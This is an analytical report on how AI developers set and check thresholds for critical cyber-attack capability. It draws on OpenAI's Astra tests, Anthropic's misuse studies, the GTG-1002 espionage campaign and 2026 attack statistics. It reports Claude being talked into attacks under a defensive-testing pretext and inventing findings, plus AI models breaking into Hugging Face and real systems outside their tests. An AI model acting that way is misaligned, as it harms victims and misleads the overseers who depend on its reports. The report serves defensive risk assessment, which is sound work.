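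On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on early results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Less than a month later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level.

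The strongest evidence came from tests in which experts gave Astra a goal and watched without helping. It broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts found that that copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to try again on the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In a separate test on recent flaws, it found two zero-days it hadn't been asked to find.

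Irregular's results are harder to reconcile with the verdict. Astra found serious zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The difference may arise because OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without internet access. The two companies may also define "hardened" differently.

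OpenAI doesn't explain how many systems count as "many", or how it established that Astra can develop exploits "of all severity levels". One browser and one operating system are not many, although the other tests add to the total. The verdict is still reasonable, because software of this kind runs on a huge number of machines and waiting for a longer list of successful attacks would be reckless. But another company with the same results could have read the same wording and rated its model only High.

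OpenAI's models have already reached Critical, the highest level on this scale, so the framework can't distinguish Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest range in about a third of the time. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as after release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the change to Astra and to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

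### Google and Anthropic

Google says it defines each critical level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable routes. This sounds like bottleneck analysis, but the published threshold doesn't list those abilities. Google runs early-warning tests to check whether a model is getting close to the level, and if the results suggest it is, experts inside and outside the company analyse the risk.

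In November 2025, Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. The model had solved nearly all of Google's hard single tasks but none of its simulated whole attacks. Google's threshold requires only enough uplift to add severe harm, so a model could reach it without completing an attack itself. Skill at the single tasks might provide that uplift to a gang that can do the rest. Settling the question would require Google's estimate of how far the model lowers attackers' costs, which Google has not published.

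Claude Mythos Preview would be hard to judge under Anthropic's wording. The model's skill at writing exploits fits the first of Anthropic's three examples quite well. The evidence for hard-to-detect intrusions was much weaker, because nobody was defending AISI's range. Since "or" joins the examples, the first could be enough, but it would still be unclear whether the model's help was "significant" and whether it made destructive attacks easier, as opposed to theft or spying.

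### A draft threshold for one scenario

A developer could write a more precise threshold by starting with one attacker and one target. The figures in this example are invented.

A criminal gang can run ready-made tools but can't write its own exploits. It wants to encrypt the systems of a regional hospital group and demand payment. The hospitals install updates within two weeks, require a code from an employee's phone at login, and have security staff on duty day and night. One victim in four pays, and the average payment is $1 million, so a successful attack earns $250,000 on average.

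A model crosses the threshold if it does either of the following:

1. It lowers the gang's expected cost per successful attack below $250,000, from a higher cost with the tools available without generative AI.
2. It takes control of the hospitals' network without human help in at least 5% of attempts, while security staff respond.

The first condition gives "significant" a meaning, because $250,000 is the point at which the gang breaks even.

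Under the evidence rule, testers with about the gang's level of skill try each stage at least 20 times on a mock hospital network, using the model with its safeguards off. They start each attempt where a successful attempt at the previous stage would have ended. The developer treats the threshold as crossed unless the results rule it out with 95% confidence. A review panel may add safeguards but not remove them.

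Now suppose a new model gets these results:

| Stage | Cost per attempt without the model | Cost with it | Success rate without it | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | $10,000 | $5,000 | 20% | 40% (8 of 20) |
| Taking control of the network | $20,000 | $10,000 | 10% | 15% (3 of 20) |
| Disabling backups and encrypting systems | $10,000 | $5,000 | 50% | 60% (12 of 20) |

If the gang has to start over after every failure, the model cuts the average cost of a successful attack from $1.42 million to about $258,000. The model is therefore just below the threshold on the best estimate.

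That estimate depends heavily on the second stage. With one more success there, the cost would have fallen to about $196,000 and the model would have crossed the threshold. Three successes in 20 are also compatible with a true success rate as high as 34%, which would make the cost about $117,000. The results don't rule out a crossing, so the evidence rule requires the developer to treat the model as having crossed.

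More testing before the developer adds the safeguards would be a poor use of money in this case. The gang breaks even when the second stage works 15.5% of the time. If the true rate were 15%, it would take more than 10,000 attempts to show with confidence that it was below break-even, and adding the safeguards would be quicker.

More testing would help with the second condition. If the model, working alone, failed in all 20 of its attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. To rule out a rate of 5% or higher, the developer needs 59 failures in a row. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's range cost $168, so 59 runs would cost about $10,000, plus whatever the developer pays the defenders.

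Other thresholds would lead to different conclusions from the same results. The model would cross a threshold that required the success rate to double at any one stage, because its users got in twice as often. It would not cross one that required doubling at every stage, or one that required a 90% fall in cost, since the fall here is 82%. Only the comparison with the gang's earnings gives a reason for choosing the number.

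That comparison is also the draft's weakest point. If hospitals stopped paying ransoms, no model could meet the first condition, however cheap the attack became. A hostile government might also attack the same hospitals at a loss. The developer would need a separate threshold for that attacker, with a cut-off that doesn't depend on profit.

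## Checking the analysis against real attacks and revising it

A threshold is based on the claim that some stage holds attackers back and that a model makes that stage easier. An analyst can check this claim against real attacks. Once attackers have the model, they should attack more often or finish sooner, or people who couldn't have managed the attack before should start succeeding. If none of this happens, the claim is probably wrong.

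### What should change if a stage was the limit

More frequent or faster attacks by familiar groups are signs of throughput uplift. Capability uplift should show up as attacks by new and less skilled attackers, perhaps with little change in the total number of attacks at first.

A rise in attacks is weak evidence of AI's effect, because attacks also rise for other reasons. Comparing attacks that depend on the stage with attacks that don't can help separate these causes. Suppose a model makes software flaws much easier to exploit but doesn't help with stealing passwords. Over a year, break-ins through flaws rise from 200 to 400, and break-ins with stolen passwords rise from 300 to 330. If that 10% rise is the background trend, break-ins through flaws would have reached 220 anyway, so AI could account for the other 180. That estimate is too high if some gangs just switched from passwords to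 flaws, since each switch lowers one count and raises the other.

If recorded attacks do not increase after a model makes a stage easier, the stage may never have been the bottleneck, another stage may be just as restrictive, attackers may not have adopted the model yet, or nobody may have recorded the new attacks. Because any of these could be used to excuse a failed prediction, an analyst should write down beforehand which attacks should increase, by roughly how much and by when.

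Britain's NCSC made a fairly good prediction of this kind in May 2025. It expected that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The NCSC named the kind of attack, the direction of change and the date, but didn't say how large the increase would be.

### What 832 banned accounts asked for

The largest published record of AI misuse sorted by attack technique comes from Anthropic. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with enough detail to match their activity to ATT&CK techniques.

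| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines | 6.5% |

Most of the 13,873 observations were of preparation. Gaining privileges, moving between machines, copying data out and causing damage together made up only 8.7%.

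That seems to fit DeepMind's survey, in which weaponization was the most expensive stage. But attackers don't necessarily ask for help with what limits them. They can write and test malware privately. The models of 2025 were still unreliable inside a network, and many attackers never get inside one. Some may also have avoided using a model during a live intrusion because the company providing it could ban them halfway through. Like Google's record of 12,000 attempts, the study has no comparison group of attackers working without AI.

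Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of Claude to develop tools fell by 12% and phishing fell by 8.6%, while looking up accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data rose by 6.2%. These shifts are modest, but they are all towards the later stages of an attack.

Guru's team also gave each account a risk score out of 100, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The score adds the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The team chose addition because multiplying would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim yet. Adding makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but the score doesn't estimate whether an attack will succeed, so the rise doesn't mean successful attacks became more common. The team concede that better detection may explain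 part of the rise.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI can now carry out work inside a network for people who once lacked the knowledge to do it. That is plausible, but attackers may not have completed every technique they asked for help with, and there is no figure for how many techniques unskilled attackers used before AI.

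ATT&CK described individual actions well but was a poor guide to how dangerous an account was. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The best single marker of risk was moving between machines. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The most dangerous attacker in the set, a spy group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out only because it had built software that let Claude link the techniques together. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add categories for this to ATT&CK.

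### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the activities of GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the group's accounts over the following ten days.

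| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Almost nothing |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to a live attack |
| Using stolen logins | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
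| Collecting data | Extracted files and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the attack so that others could continue it | Nothing |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. In its example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In its example of extracting a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. If Claude's shortest times are paired with the shortest human times, and the longest with the longest, people supplied 3% to 5% of the hours in these examples. Anthropic's overall estimate of the human share is presumably higher because it includes choosing targets and starting each campaign.

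By Amdahl's law, a team that hands over 80% to 90% of its labour to an AI can run five to ten times as many operations with the same staff. That estimate is probably too high here, because Anthropic inferred the split from the pace and pattern of requests rather than from the hours people would have needed to do the same work. Someone also had to check the results, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting logins that didn't work or "discoveries" that were already public.

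The campaign is some evidence against the idea that weaponization is the main bottleneck. The group relied overwhelmingly on free, publicly available testing tools and wrote little malware of its own. Most of its development work went into connecting those tools to the model. AI seems to have eased a shortage of labour and the difficulty of linking stages, and the kill chain has no separate stage for either.

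The group was also well funded, so the case is good evidence of throughput uplift but weak evidence about novices. It does show why a model too inconsistent to attack alone may still be dangerous. That same November, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below its High threshold, mainly because the model wasn't consistent enough. The spies had already worked around the same weakness in another company's model by approving the important steps themselves.

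### Autumn 2026

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) dates a large rise in AI-assisted attacks to September 2026. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) explains that the attackers combined software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

The attacks were faster and cheaper but used familiar weaknesses, which fits a shortage of labour better than a shortage of zero-days.

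Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) includes a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most reported a sharp rise in October, often between 30% and 100%. The table shows some of their answers.

| Firm | Incidents in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than twice its 2026 average |
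| Kroll | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% on a year earlier, with severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos | Flat, though billable hours rose 23% |
| Huntress | Flat |

These firms sell help with breaches, so they gain from alarm, but the two flat results make the survey more believable. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Those victims presumably called other firms, so counts of requests will include some of them several times. Counts of accepted cases can understate any increase, because a firm at full capacity can't take on more.

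Rapid7's answer about severe incidents matters most for thresholds. If minor intrusions are rising and severe ones aren't, AI has so far mostly helped attackers do more of the easy work. But one firm's caseload is weak evidence for that, and counting incidents gives every severe case the same weight. In the same month, thieves took $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a theft that could outweigh thousands of small break-ins.

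Some signs also point to weaker attackers, though they are harder to interpret. An analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike told CyberScoop about an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without giving any technical instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in a database. A person with no technical skill could apparently have done this, but nobody knows whether this attacker had any.

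### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

AI's effect is easiest to count in the discovery of software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 in the public catalogue of flaws by 13 November. A separate count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%.

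If the 1.4% share applies to both years, the number of exploited flaws doubled along with the total, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222. The stable share therefore doesn't show that attackers can't use the flaws AI finds.

The stable share is mild evidence that a shortage of flaws had been limiting attackers. If attackers had already had more flaws than they could use, doubling the supply would have left the number exploited at about 670, and the share would have fallen to 0.7%.

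There are two good reasons not to rely on this too heavily, though. First, the catalogue mostly records what researchers and software makers find and publish, while an attacker who finds a zero-day keeps it secret. Second, attackers may have become better at writing exploits at the same time. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) supports the second reason. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google counted 141 flaws that were both published and exploited from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's figure for the growth as almost 100%, presumably from a different comparison.

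Google attributed the rise to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws, not to a surge in new zero-days. Its analysts think attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what a fix repaired. If so, defenders are finding the flaws, and AI is helping attackers with the stage of weaponization that follows discovery. A developer who responded to the doubled count by tightening only its tests of discovery would miss that stage.

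Exploit writing may still be lagging behind discovery. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, quotes a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping research more than exploitation. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that VulnCheck had reviewed 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, a pace only about 40% above 2025. Many of the AI-written ones were fake, and the most common reason for rejecting an entry was that it contained no exploit code. These public counts may miss good exploits, since attackers have little reason to publish them.

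The 1.4% may also rise, because attackers have had a year or more to exploit the flaws of early 2025 but only weeks to exploit those of October 2026. The figure is a share of flaws, not attacks, so it would be the same whether attackers used each flaw against one victim or ten thousand.

### Where the limit moves

When a model greatly reduces the work needed for one stage of an attack, the other stages make up a larger share of the total work, even though they haven't changed. In this hypothetical ransomware attack, AI cuts the time needed to gain access from 60 days to six.

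| Stage | Days before | Share before | Days after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60 | 60% | 6 | 13% |
| Working inside the network | 22 | 22% | 22 | 48% |
| Turning the attack into money | 10 | 10% | 10 | 22% |
| Hiding from defenders | 8 | 8% | 8 | 17% |

Hiding from defenders was below DeepMind's 10% cut-off and is now well above it. An evaluator who still used the old list of bottlenecks would concentrate on a stage with little left to save and wouldn't test hiding from defenders.

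For a gang that attacks continuously, the slowest stage also sets how many attacks it can finish. Suppose its one negotiator can handle five victims a month. If AI raises the number of break-ins from four a month to 40, the gang collects only one more ransom a month. Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters about an American firm that agreed to pay a ransom, but the criminals replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity. This is only one anecdote, but it is what we would expect to see if the limit had moved from breaking in to collecting ransoms.

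The victims may not benefit much, because a company whose systems stay locked while it waits its turn to pay could be worse off than one that can pay at once. When gangs can break in faster than they can collect, their earnings are therefore a poor guide to damage.

The limit may also move to gaining access by other means. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides can find flaws with similar tools, the advantage will shift to whatever people still do better than AI. It suggests niche skills, operations against physical equipment and recruiting insiders. Better models won't reduce the bribe an employee demands, and puzzle-based tests of individual attack stages cover none of these three areas well.

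### Defenders change the costs too

How hard an attack is depends on its target, so defenders can make attacks harder while models are making them easier. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses of AI for this: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Stronger systems are harder for attackers to get into, and the other two uses make it harder for them to stay hidden.

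In Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), David Chismon of the NCSC says attackers currently find AI easier to use than defenders do. He expects attacks to grow because automated defences can't keep pace.

Slow updating makes this worse. Suppose attackers need ten days to turn a published fix into an exploit. A company that installs updates after 30 days is exposed for 20 days, and one that installs them after seven isn't exposed at all. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the slow company is exposed for 29 days, 45% longer than before, and the quick one loses its complete protection and is exposed for six. An analyst who assumes a well-run target therefore has to revise the estimate even if the target hasn't changed anything.

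The NCSC's December advice follows the same logic, telling organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That will be difficult because Google's count of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, while IT departments did not double in size. The Record reports that the NCSC's technology chief had warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". Hurried updates also break things, and American policymakers have been dealing with outages that seem to be partly the result. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends choosing what to fix first based on which flaws attackers use, which machines are exposed and what a failure would cost the business. If only about one flaw in 70 gets exploited, this could save most of the work.

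Fixes do accumulate, however. NCSC officials believe good security practice would prevent nearly everything they have seen this autumn. If enough organisations follow it, the surge will shrink even as models get better, so a developer shouldn't take the drop as a sign that its models have become less capable.

### Why recorded misuse lags behind capability

Attackers take time to adopt new tools, so a few months without a rise in attacks does not prove that a warning was wrong. In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. By 22 September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but Martin had no comparable rise in attacks to report. Two months later, the NCSC dated the rise in attacks to that September.

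Much misuse also goes unseen. A victim usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the exploit, and successful spies avoid discovery. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and nobody has a comparable view of open models running on an attacker's own machine. The groups that CrowdStrike tracks often use older open models because those models' safeguards are easy to overcome. Developers restrict their strongest models, so recorded misuse mostly shows what weaker ones can do.

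Other errors could instead exaggerate the recent rise. Security firms may call an attack "AI-powered" on slight evidence, and investigators who look harder for AI will find more of it. But these errors do little to explain why so many victims sought help that the firms they called were overwhelmed.

A developer should therefore react quickly to a rise in misuse and slowly to the absence of one, though a long quiet period after wide release is some evidence that the bottleneck remains. As an invented example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has removed a bottleneck. If it has, there is a 70% chance that nothing visible will happen in the first three months and a 20% chance that nothing visible will happen in the first year. If it hasn't, the chance is 95% for either period. Three quiet months should then lower the analyst's estimate to 42%, and a quiet year should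 lower it to 17%.

### When to redo the analysis

A developer should keep a few records up to date between model releases:

- how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its fix comes out;
- how attackers first got in, with severe incidents counted separately;
- how much human time went into AI-run attacks, where investigators can tell;
- what banned accounts were asking for, ideally pooled with other developers' records.

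The simplest safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, since nobody notices every change as it happens. Some events should prompt an earlier review.

| What happens | What the developer should redo |
|---|---|
| A model halves the cost of a bottleneck stage | Recalculate every stage's share and test any stage that now qualifies |
| A new harness lets an older model finish a range | Retest every model that is still available |
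| Attacks rise in a way the analysis didn't predict | Review the list of bottlenecks with people who investigate breaches |
| A predicted rise hasn't come after a year | Look for another stage that may be limiting attackers |
| Defenders widely adopt a new protection | Re-estimate the cost and success rate of the stages it affects |
| An attack fits none of the archetypes | Add a provisional archetype and test models on it |

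Halving is an arbitrary trigger, but a developer who picks a figure in advance is less likely to find reasons to wait.

Changing the basket of attacks makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. A developer could do what price statisticians do, which is to price the old and new baskets together for one period and then join the two series. If the index has fallen from 100 to 60 by the time of the switch, and the new basket then gets 25% cheaper, the joined index falls to 45. The threshold shouldn't move automatically with the index, though, because a new basket may contain attacks that do much more damage.

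The usual baseline, the cost of an attack without AI, is not very useful when AI makes a new kind of attack practical. Suppose an attacker wants to search 10,000 companies for a forgotten access key. At two hours each, a person would need 2,500 working days, which would cost $5 million at the rate in DeepMind's survey, so nobody would have tried it. If an AI agent can search a company for $1, the whole search costs $10,000. That is 99.8% less, but it is more useful to know that anyone with $10,000 can now do this, and how much damage they could cause. The developer should estimate that damage, test current models on the whole attack, and give the attack its own threshold instead of averaging it into the basket. Once real cases appear, investigators' records can replace the guesses.

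Some of these events may have no attacker. Martin reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed logins. No criminal had weighed the cost against the likely gain, so measuring how much cheaper the attack had become would not have predicted these events. For such cases, a developer needs to know how often a model leaves its test environment and how far it gets before someone stops it.
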